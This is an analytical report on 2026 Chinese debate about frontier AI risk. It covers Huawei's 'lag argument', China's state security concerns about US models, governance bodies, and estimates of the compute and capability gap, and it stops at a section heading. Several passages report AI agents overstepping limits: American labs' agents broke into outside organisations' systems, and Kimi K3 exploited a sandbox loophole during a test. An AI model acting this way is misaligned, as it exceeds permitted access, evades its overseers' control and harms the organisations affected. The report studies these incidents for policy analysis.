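# Chinese views of frontier AI risk: the claim that domestic developers are not yet exposed, and state security concerns about foreign models

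## Background: the institutions, the terms and the events of 2026

On 17 September 2026, Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, told reporters in Shanghai that Chinese AI developers, who have less computing power than their American rivals, may not yet be able to see the risks those rivals report. In an article published four days earlier, Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, named two American AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a change in cyberattack and defence that seriously endangers China's critical infrastructure.

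Xu sees little risk from advanced AI in China and Chen sees grave risk, but they are discussing different dangers. Xu, in remarks carried in The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*, was talking about danger from the models that a country's own developers build and run. Chen, in passages quoted in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, was talking about what another country's models could do to Chinese networks. The two claims can both be true, and an American lead would make both more likely. They also rest on different evidence. Xu's depends on how Chinese models behave in tests, while Chen's depends on what the American models can do and who can get access to them.

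### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that led the field a year ago may be ordinary now, so a claim about "frontier risks" needs a date.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Testing a model also takes compute, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* defines compute scarcity as limited access to leading chips for training, running models and safety evaluation. A developer short of chips may therefore have weaker models and be less able to find their flaws.

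An open-weight model is one whose developer has released its parameters, or weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese speakers, including Xu, usually say "open source", which is a looser term because a developer can release the weights and still keep the training data private. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains that Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their leading models private. Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model, but they can also alter it and pass it on with little oversight.

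Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It lets a developer with little compute gain some of a stronger model's abilities without spending as much as the developer that reached them first. People in Washington who want a larger American lead therefore call for measures against distillation together with export controls on chips. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes repeatedly hearing calls for this combination on a visit there.

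Two more terms concern what AI systems might do by themselves. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers or operators cannot direct or stop. The term covers cases ranging from an agent (a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) getting around the limits of a test to a hypothetical future system that gathers resources, copies itself and competes with people for power. Chinese official documents use it for the whole range, so it is worth checking which kind of case a speaker means. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. The main worry is that if each generation arrives faster than the last, people will have less time to notice and correct faults.

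### Who speaks for whom

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence ministry. According to Martin (2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), it oversees the intelligence and secret police apparatus and answers to the Communist Party's top political-legal body.

The main regulator of the internet and AI is a separate body, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). According to CNA, Chinese companies kept chatbots off the market for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August. The CAC also manages *China Cyberspace*, the magazine in which Chen, the intelligence minister, published his warning.

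Much of the CAC's guidance on AI safety is developed in National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards body formed by the Standardization Administration, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the CAC directed work on the newest version of its AI safety framework, while the committee organised research institutes and companies to draft it, including the CAC's own data and technology centre. A Korean analysis, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, counts 26 drafting bodies. It describes the framework as a basis for national standards, which in turn inform the industry rules that companies work from. The law firm Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* called the first version, from 2024, non-binding guidance. Such a framework is best read as a preview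 of obligations, some of which may later become binding.

Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris in February 2025 and describe it as their counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers*, found that it was a looser body, a coalition of existing universities and research centres whose main job was to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It is not a regulator, and it did not appear set up to test frontier models itself, although some members, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models. Its leaders claim the government's support. Singer and colleagues thought the claim credible but could not determine the exact relationship. Their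 account is from June 2025, so the association may have changed since.

Private companies build most of the models, and RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) credits them, more than the state, with the industry's growth. DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen models), Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot (Kimi) come up repeatedly. In a question-and-answer record that Huawei (2026) published, Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip arm HiSilicon, counted three or four Chinese developers in the top tier and expected the country to have six or seven frontier laboratories within two years.

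Huawei is involved mainly as a supplier. It makes the Ascend line of AI chips and is China's main domestic source of the computing equipment needed to train advanced models, largely because of American export controls on Nvidia's best chips. Xu said that Ascend had probably passed Nvidia in the Chinese market, on the figures Huawei can count, and that supply still fell far short of domestic demand (both remarks are in the Chinese record, 中国经济网's *华为开创AI时代计算架构*, 2026). So when Xu described what "AI model providers in China" can and cannot perceive, he was largely describing Huawei's current and prospective customers.

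### How much weight each statement carries

A phrase in an official Chinese statement is better evidence of a settled position if it repeats a top leader's words than if the official seems to have coined it. In a July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping distinguished "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* read the wording as a possible sign of worry that AI systems might behave unpredictably. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) shows that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, used the same pair of words on 15 September.

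Chen's article fits the pattern. He signed it as both minister and secretary of the ministry's Party committee, and he began from Xi's instructions on AI (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). His complaint about countries that invoke national security to justify technology controls also echoes Xi's July speech, as The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* points out. An article like this publicly commits a ministry and is very unlikely to stray from the leadership's line, but it is not law and places no duty on any company. It also reflects Chen's job. The Business Times observes that he sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. The article is therefore strong evidence of what the security service worries about, but weaker evidence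 of what the government will do about AI in general.

Editorials in state newspapers show which arguments Beijing is content to see in print, but they don't bind any ministry. On 13 September the *Global Times* called Anthropic's appeal for a slowdown a "Cold War playbook", and the next day *China Daily* called the American executives' appeals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance. The Foreign Ministry is a better guide to China's position towards other governments, and its tone was milder. Guo complained of "fearmongering" on 14 September, but a day later he called for stronger safeguards to keep AI "from getting out of control", which is close to what the American executives had been saying.

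Xu was speaking for Huawei, which sells chips, and his advice that Chinese developers should speed up suits its business. He was probably not drumming up orders, since Huawei already cannot meet demand. More plausibly, he has an interest in expanding chip production, which he asked the supply chain to do in the same session. Other executives have described the industry quite differently. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates an exchange on the state broadcaster in which Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, said that Chinese AI had gone from follower to the "global first tier". Alibaba sells models, so it too has a commercial interest in how the industry is described, and neither executive's remark can replace a measurement of how advanced Chinese AI is.

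Scholars are harder to classify because academics in China are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. Singer and colleagues note that many advise senior Party figures. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University is an outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, sits on a national strategic advisory committee on AI. What they say at a conference may well resemble what they tell officials in private, so it is of more interest than ordinary academic opinion, but it is still advice rather than policy. Singer and colleagues judged that the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to be included in global discussions, even though several of the scholars behind it seem sincerely afraid of catastrophe.

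### April to December 2026

In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which Chen singled out five months later. In July it emerged that agents from American laboratories had reached the computer systems of outside organisations. One of these was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to CNA, it used an open-weight Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyse the intrusion by OpenAI's agents.

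The September events took place within six days. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay in favour of pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it and Elon Musk agreed, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 called a rare moment of harmony among fierce competitors (*华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”*, 2026). In the passage that Qian quotes, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party.

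Chen's article, published on the Sunday, did not mention the American calls to slow down, and The Business Times saw no sign of coordinated timing. On Monday 14 September, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which revises the list of risks and the measures against them. TC260 had also presented the first version at cybersecurity week, in September 2024, so the annual schedule explains the date better than Amodei's essay does. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a summary by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻, the framework makes government responsible for rules, standards and monitoring, and gives companies the main responsibility for safety from design to withdrawal.

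Xu spoke on Thursday 17 September, at Huawei's annual Connect conference. A journalist had asked him what Huawei thought of the American calls for a slowdown, so his remark, unlike Chen's article or the framework, was a direct reply to the debate in the United States. He was speaking aloud in a press session, so his wording supports less close reading than a text that a ministry has drafted and cleared. Huawei published an English record of the session on 30 September and, according to IT之家, a Chinese one on 5 October.

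Later in September Xi met President Donald Trump in Washington, and the two governments announced an AI dialogue and an emergency channel for reporting AI incidents. Brookings advertised a discussion of both for 23 November in *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* Amodei and Altman each published another essay on 30 November (the date is from DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*).

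Two days after that, Chinese scholars replied at a forum on AI cooperation and governance in Hong Kong. According to the Xinhua report *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (谢, 2026), the hosts were the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen told the audience, and he wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*, presents the panel as a rejection of the American appeals. Xue Lan, who moderated, cautioned that the companies that build leading models may not know in advance when one of them is about to cross the limits set for it. This caution is in tension with Xu's expectation that Chinese developers will feel the risks once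 their models are strong enough.

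## The argument that Chinese developers cannot yet perceive frontier risks

Xu's answer to the question about an American slowdown is eight sentences long in Huawei's English record. It contains most of what can be called the lag argument, which is that Chinese developers have less compute and weaker models than the leading American companies, so they do not yet encounter the risks those companies report. The strength of Xu's claim differs between versions of the answer.

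### What Xu said

There are four versions of Xu's answer: the Reuters account carried in The Standard, Huawei's English record, and two Chinese texts. IT之家's summary of Huawei's Chinese post matches the English record almost line by line, while a fuller text from the business news site 中国经济网 is worded differently in places.

| | Reuters, in The Standard | English record, Huawei | Chinese text, 中国经济网 |
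|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced American models are | Perhaps only their developers know, given their "massive computing power" | The same, but Chinese models are mostly open source and their progress is "relatively transparent" | As in the English record |
| How people in China perceive the risks | Perhaps they "cannot" perceive them | The "market feeling" about them "might be weaker" | They may not feel them strongly |
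| What should happen next | Developers "may need to" speed up until they can feel the risks | Developers "need to" speed up to reach that level | China should speed up for now, and may share the American view once it really feels the risks |

The difference between "cannot" and "weaker" matters because if Chinese developers cannot perceive a risk, their lack of alarm is not evidence that the risk is absent. A weaker perception would mean that they have noticed the risk and judged it less pressing. Xu presumably spoke in Chinese, so Reuters may have been quoting an interpreter, and Huawei had time to edit its records before publishing them. Either could explain the discrepancy. It seems fairest to attribute to Xu only what the versions share: American developers have more compute, people in China sense the risks less, and Chinese developers should go faster.

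The versions also differ on why Chinese developers should go faster. In both English versions, feeling the risks is the level they should reach by speeding up. In the Chinese text, it is a later point at which China might change its mind, and Xu does not give it as a reason for speeding up. Some press reports gave Xu a stronger position than he clearly states in any of these versions. 經濟通 (2026), in *華為：中國AI開發水平暫未面臨美企所指安全風險階段*, reported him as arguing that developers can advance the technology and control its dangers together only by speeding up until they feel the risks. Neither the English record nor the Chinese text contains such a sentence. IT之家 asked in its headline how else Chinese developers would experience the risk, and Stan (2026), in *Huawei’s chairman says Chinese AI can’t yet see the risks*, points out that the *New York Post* also presented seeing the dangers as the purpose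 of the acceleration.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. More compute gives more capable models. Xu takes this for granted in his answer and has stated it elsewhere. At the 2025 Connect conference he called computing power "key to AI" and said this was "especially true in China", according to Huawei's own report of the speech.
2. Some risks appear only in more capable models. Xu never states this, but he needs it. Without it there would be no "level" at which Chinese developers begin to feel what American ones feel.
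3. Chinese developers have less compute than the leading American developers. Xu states this.
4. So Chinese developers do not yet meet, or do not yet perceive, the risks that the American developers report. Xu states this with a "maybe" or a "might".
5. So Chinese developers should speed up, while balancing development against risk. Xu states both halves.

The fourth step follows from the first three only if nothing else has made up for the missing compute. Better training methods and distillation could partly do so, but Xu doesn't discuss either. He also never explicitly calls Chinese models weaker (that wording is from IT之家's headline), although he refers to the "level and cadence" of development in the two countries and tells Chinese developers to reach a higher level.

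The argument also has an internal tension. If only the American companies know how advanced their models are, then Xu doesn't know how far behind the Chinese ones are, or what they are missing. He infers a gap in experience from a gap in chips, and otherwise takes the American companies at their word. He was more generous than many in China in allowing that the Americans might be seeing something real. Hall, Pan and Baptista, who covered the session for Reuters, describe Chinese commentators who presented the slowdown proposals as an attempt to restrain competitors.

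His remark about openness also complicates the argument. If Chinese models are mostly open, people outside the companies that built them can test them, and a developer that missed a danger in its own model would have trouble keeping others from finding it.

### Absent, unseen or small

The fourth step covers three different claims, and the evidence that would support one of them could count against another.

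The risk may be absent from Chinese models because they lack the abilities that produce it. Reuters' paraphrase, that Chinese developers may not be advanced enough to experience the risks, suggests this reading. If this reading is right, a competent tester would not find the dangerous behaviour in a Chinese model.

The risk may instead be present but undetected, a reading that Reuters' word "cannot" allows. A developer might lack the chips or staff to run long safety tests, or might not be in the habit of looking for risks. A competent tester would then find something the developer had missed. This is the literal meaning of being unable to perceive a risk, but it is a much less comfortable claim for a Chinese company to make about its industry, and it seems unlikely that Xu meant it.

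The risk may also be present and known but still small, so developers reasonably put other things first. This reading best fits the Chinese text, in which people do not feel the risk strongly. If it is right, testers would find the same kinds of misbehaviour as in American models, but milder or rarer.

Two cases bear on these claims, at least for agents. Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* cites a finding by the American company Frontier Security that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, during a cybersecurity test. It also cites a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warns that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". The Kimi case is hard to reconcile with the claim that such risks are absent from Chinese models, and the DeepSeek warning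 with the claim that Chinese developers cannot see them. For misbehaving agents, the easiest claim to defend is that the risk is small, since exploiting a loophole in a test is much less serious than what OpenAI's agents did in July, when they broke into another company's systems. But these are only two cases, and they provide little evidence about other dangers, such as help with building weapons.

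Huawei's own forecasts also fit poorly with the idea that agent risks are absent. In the week of Xu's remarks, the company projected as many as 900 billion active agents by 2035 and, according to The Standard, named agent security and privacy as crucial technologies.

### Why "speed up" does not follow

None of the three claims supports the fifth step by itself. If the risk is absent, building more capable models faster will bring it sooner. If the risk is present but unseen, the obvious remedy is more testing, which a developer can begin on the models it already has. If the risk is small, a developer may have no reason to slow down yet, but that does not give it a reason to accelerate. The argument needs another premise about why more speed would be good.

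One candidate premise is that people must encounter a risk before they can learn to manage it. 經濟通 included this premise in its paraphrase, and it has some merit. Researchers can study a failure more easily when they have a system that fails, and safeguards designed for imagined behaviour may miss what real systems do. For example, a developer may well build a poor test environment if it has never seen an agent escape one.

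But the premise does not show that developers need to race. Meeting a risk requires access to a model that shows it, and a developer can build one slowly and under close guard. It can also learn from others' failures. In the week Xu spoke, OpenAI announced that it would regularly disclose unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and any Chinese developer can read those disclosures. Thorbecke proposes going further, with channels through which companies and researchers in the two countries exchange such information directly. If the aim is to understand the danger, learning from others looks cheaper than building a model that reproduces it.

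Learning about risks by encountering them also works only if the first encounter is mild. In the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's own regulators warned that AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", as quoted in a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026). Such a leap could take developers from perceiving little risk to facing a serious one without enough time to prepare. Faster development would shorten whatever time they had.

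The other argument, that falling behind is itself a danger, does support acceleration. According to Mint, Beijing reacted with alarm when Anthropic released Mythos, which can find security flaws automatically, and pushed Chinese companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had done so. A country that expects foreign models to probe its networks has a reason to want equally strong models for defence, whatever risks its own models carry. Xu used similar reasoning about chips in the same session. He said China could not keep depending on a supplier that might sell to it one day and refuse the next, and that a less advanced chip with an assured supply was better than constant worry.

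Once this premise is accepted, though, the first four steps are hardly needed, because fear of falling behind would be a reason to speed up even if Chinese models were already dangerous. The lag argument instead answers the objection that speeding up is too risky, since the dangers that worry the Americans would still be some way off. The most coherent reading of Xu's answer is probably that rivalry is the reason to speed up and the lag makes doing so look safe.

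### Engineers, Qian and Tang Jie

Others shared Xu's view. The report in Mint describes engineers at leading Chinese laboratories for whom talk of the apocalypse "feels like a first-world problem". Researchers there said they still trailed American laboratories by months or more, even as several Chinese models climbed the global rankings. Some considered a threat to human existence a distant concern because the technology was so young.

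These comments are better evidence than Xu's about the mood inside the laboratories, since they come from people who build models. The evidence is still fairly thin, because the report mostly paraphrases the engineers and doesn't give their names or number. The engineers were also answering a narrower question. Xu's "type of risk" covers anything that American developers have reported, whereas an engineer who regards human extinction as remote can still worry about an agent that breaks into a hospital's network.

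Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, told the *Journal* that people in American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster and closer to the frontier. Stan reasonably presented this as outside agreement with Xu's premise, but Qian added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating AI's effects on society. If Chinese laboratories see fewer dangerous things partly because they look less, some of the risk may be present but unseen, and catching up in compute would not fix this. Qian does not recommend going faster in the quoted remarks.

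Thorbecke reports that Qian has also argued that many people in the West underestimate China's progress in recursive self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. This view weakens the lag argument in one important area. The difference in vocabulary could also keep a Chinese developer from realising that an American warning applies to its own work.

Mint reports that Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would work for the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, under the name "Touch High Project". A researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in alarm over the same line of research. Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for understanding how AI systems reach their decisions. His proposal to spend on the danger in advance, while pursuing the research that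 might produce it, fits badly with the idea that a developer has to feel a risk before it can start managing it. However, this was only a promise to employees, and the self-improvement work may well move faster than the safety work.

### Earlier forms of the idea

The part of the argument about compute is much older than the part about risk. IT之家's *华为徐直军称AI就是个暴力计算，昇腾910芯片不会放在手机里* reports what Xu told journalists in August 2019, when Huawei launched its Ascend 910 chip. He said AI was in a sense brute-force computing, asked how anyone could succeed without a great deal of computing power, and called the shortage of it the biggest problem in AI research. He said Google produced more of the important results because it could finish in minutes a calculation that might take others a month. His remarks did not address safety. By 2026 the argument also held that less compute meant fewer alarming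 discoveries.

The first prominent call for a slowdown included a version of the lag argument. In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. This implied that the danger began at the frontier, and developers who had not reached GPT-4's level, including the Chinese developers of the time, could have kept catching up while complying with the pause. In his answer, Xu also separates leaders from followers, but he goes beyond exempting followers and advises them to hurry.

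Chinese companies were behind, but they still faced delays at home that same year as they waited for the CAC's chatbot rules. The regulator was responding to risks that did not depend on being at the frontier, such as what a chatbot might tell the public.

By January 2026, Chinese developers were openly discussing how they compared with the United States. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) covers a Beijing summit co-hosted by Tsinghua University and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), where senior figures from Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke.

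### The best case for the argument, and Huawei's interest in it

American executives say they are frightened and many Chinese engineers are not, though both groups know a great deal about AI. The lag argument can explain this disagreement without assuming that the Americans are inventing dangers or that the Chinese are careless. If some dangers appear first in the most capable models, and companies test those models privately before release, then people at those companies will be frightened first. Their competitors will hear about the dangers second-hand and may suspect a commercial motive.

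If the argument is right, concern in Chinese laboratories should grow as their models improve, and Xu expects them eventually to feel as the American companies do. DeepSeek's warning about agents may be an early sign of this. If so, it supports the mechanism Xu describes, but also shows that the period in which Chinese developers feel little risk is ending.

Huawei's production plans suggest that Chinese developers will soon encounter frontier risks, if more compute leads to more capable models and more capable models bring new risks. Xu said that equipment based on Huawei's Ascend 950DT training chip would reach customers in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and that much model training would move to it from next year. Huawei is already deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 processors. Liao Heng estimated that today's foundation models have around five trillion parameters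 and expected Chinese laboratories to aim for 10 to 40 trillion within two years. However, parameter counts are a crude guide to capability, and Huawei may miss its dates.

Chinese developers would face the risks that an American model posed in April 2026 once they reached that model's level, even if the United States stayed ahead indefinitely. On this reading, the argument gives them some time to prepare, and it would make sense to build safeguards before the new chips arrive. Xu's advice to balance development and risk is consistent with that, but he didn't ask for it specifically.

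An obvious objection is that Huawei sells the compute that Xu says is lacking. He made his 2019 remarks when Huawei launched the Ascend 910, his 2025 remarks when it unveiled new clusters, and his 2026 remarks when it presented the architecture behind the latest cluster. He has made the same point for seven years, which suggests that he did not invent it to answer Amodei, but it has been the sales case for Ascend throughout. He had another interest too, because a slowdown enforced by governments would be a large intervention in the market that Huawei supplies. *AI危機丨華為* (信報, 2026) reports him saying that all entrepreneurs want China and the United States to coexist peacefully and the two governments to stay out of the market.

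Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, gave similar practical advice that month. According to IT之家, he said that safety and speed do not conflict, saw no need for new AI safety laws, and claimed that nobody in China talks about AI doom. The last claim is wrong, since the framework that Chinese regulators published in 2025 discusses AI competing with humanity for control. Unlike Huang, Xu thinks there is a trade-off between safety and speed, but that China has yet to feel it. Both men's companies sell AI chips, so it is reasonable to suspect that this shared interest helps explain why they both conclude, from such different premises, that development should continue at speed.

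Xu's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt some steps of his argument than others. He is a good witness on the shortage of compute, because Huawei knows how many orders it has and he was admitting that his company cannot meet demand and that its chips may be less advanced. The laboratories and independent testers are better placed than a supplier to judge whether Chinese models already carry the risks that American developers report. Xu's commercial interest bears most directly on his advice to speed up, which is also the step his other premises support least.

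## How far Chinese developers lag in compute and in capability

The best-supported part of Xu's argument is that Chinese developers have less compute than the leading American ones. Estimates of the gap range from about five times to a hundred times because they measure different things. The best Chinese developers' released models were probably six or seven months behind in capability in late 2026, a much smaller lag than their shortage of compute would suggest.

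### Compute

At the Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, Lin and other executives blamed limited computing capacity and American export controls. They said American infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger and Chinese companies had to use what they had for current projects. Tang Jie of Z.ai warned that the gap between the two countries might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

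The executives may have stressed the shortage to lobby Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to an analyst cited in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). But outside estimates mostly fall at the lower end of Lin's range. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the American advantage in total computing power at ten times in November 2025. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk uses the think tank IFP's figure of 16 times, which compares the top laboratories in each country and includes the compute that Chinese ones rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same number for the two countries as a whole, so it may be the same estimate described more loosely.

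AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* gives the lowest figure, about five times. It tentatively estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, those numbers imply that American companies bought roughly six times as much computing power that year. Individual start-ups are worse off than the national totals suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

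Huawei cannot fill the gap, because it cannot meet domestic demand and its chips are weaker. Practitioners at the World AI Conference in July told Asia Society's contributors that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading international ones, and one called them "less than H100", an Nvidia chip from 2022. Huawei compensates by linking many chips together, with 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system. This is an expensive but workable way to train models, though it does less to lower the cost of running them. Adapting models to Huawei's chips also takes engineers' time.

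For these reasons, Chinese developers still did most of their frontier training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they accessed through offshore partners. This access depends on American rules, and by November the US Commerce Department had tightened those on renting computing capacity to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases as a result.

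Training compute for individual models is harder to establish because developers rarely publish it. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, adjusted for their difficulty.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
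|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |

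On these figures, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 about 86 times as much. Both ratios fall within Lin's range, but the American figures are the least certain in the table, and Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok models are inefficient for their size. Epoch AI has no estimates for newer American models such as GPT-5.5, so the gap in the latest training runs is unknown. Kimi K2.5 scored far above GPT-4 with less than a third of its compute, so compute is a guide to capability only among models from about the same time.

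### Turning a compute gap into a time lag

Suppose that the leader's training compute grows by a factor of *r* each year and that the follower always has 1/*g* as much. The follower will have today's leading amount after *L* years, where *r* multiplied by itself *L* times equals *g*. Solving for *L* gives:

*L* = ln *g* / ln *r*

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap means a lag of about 17 months, a 16-fold gap about 21 months, and a hundredfold gap about 34 months. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, it is not very sensitive to the gap's size, and a follower that doubled its share of the leader's compute would gain only about five months. If compute grew threefold a year instead, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of 25 months.

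The formula assumes that the same compute gives both sides the same results at any date. In practice training methods improve, and followers learn many of the improvements. IFP used the historical relationship between compute and capabilities to estimate that its 16-fold gap amounts to a lag of only 13 months. The formula also gives 13 months if "effective" compute grows about 13-fold a year, for example because training compute grows fivefold and better methods, available to both sides, make each operation 2.6 times as useful. IFP may not have reasoned this way, but shared methods could account for most of the difference between 21 months and 13.

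### The measured lag

Most measured lags are shorter still. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on the ECI by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The second comparison includes models from any country, but it is a reasonable proxy for China's lag because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

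The four-month gap looks larger when measured in points. It averaged 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

One reason for the discrepancy is that a lag can be measured backward or forward. The backward lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the forward lag is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated both after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. By its estimate, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the backward measure. On the forward measure, Moonshot and Z.ai would each need nearly nine months from the April release of Claude Mythos Preview to match it, if their recent rates of improvement held, and the Chinese frontier as a whole would need 11 months.

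The forward-looking lag is more relevant to Xu's claim because it indicates when Chinese developers will have a model like the ones that alarmed American developers, but it is less certain because it is a forecast. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* mentions two other forecasts: the end of 2026, from a co-founder of Z.ai, and February 2027, from the think tank IAPS. Z.ai's claim in August to have matched Mythos already looks premature, since in December 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent "within months".

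The measured lag depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* (2026) compared when closed and open models first passed the same scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. The result was about the same for Chinese open models alone. The lag is probably smaller on public benchmarks because developers of open models train towards those tests or fail to remove the answers from their training data. But private benchmarks may overstate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which sometimes degrade a model's performance.

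Kimi K3 shows how large these effects can be. On the Artificial Analysis index, which heavily weights agents and short coding problems, it was only about one and a half months behind. Moonshot reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks it listed, but none of the 35 tested cyberattack, biology or chemistry, which are among the abilities that worry American developers most.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives an impression of near parity. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* reports the Index's finding that the performance gap has "effectively closed", and Daily AI Bites (2026) puts the remaining gap at 2.7%. This is a difference in performance scores, so it can be converted to a lag in months only if we know how fast the scores rise. On Epoch AI's index, for example, scores rose about 27% from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026,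 and at that average rate a 2.7% difference would equal nearly four months of progress. Stanford's percentage may be based on a quite different scale, but a small percentage is compatible with a lag of several months.

ChinaTalk estimates that the lag is six to seven months, starting from Epoch AI's average, and notes that most other estimates are similar. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, whose tests include cyber tasks, put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind. There is less agreement about the trend. The institute thinks the lag has shrunk since 2025, whereas *How far behind are open models* found that it had grown since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Tom's Hardware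 suggests it could reach nine months as the United States restricts chips and distillation.

### Why the measured lag is shorter than the compute gap implies

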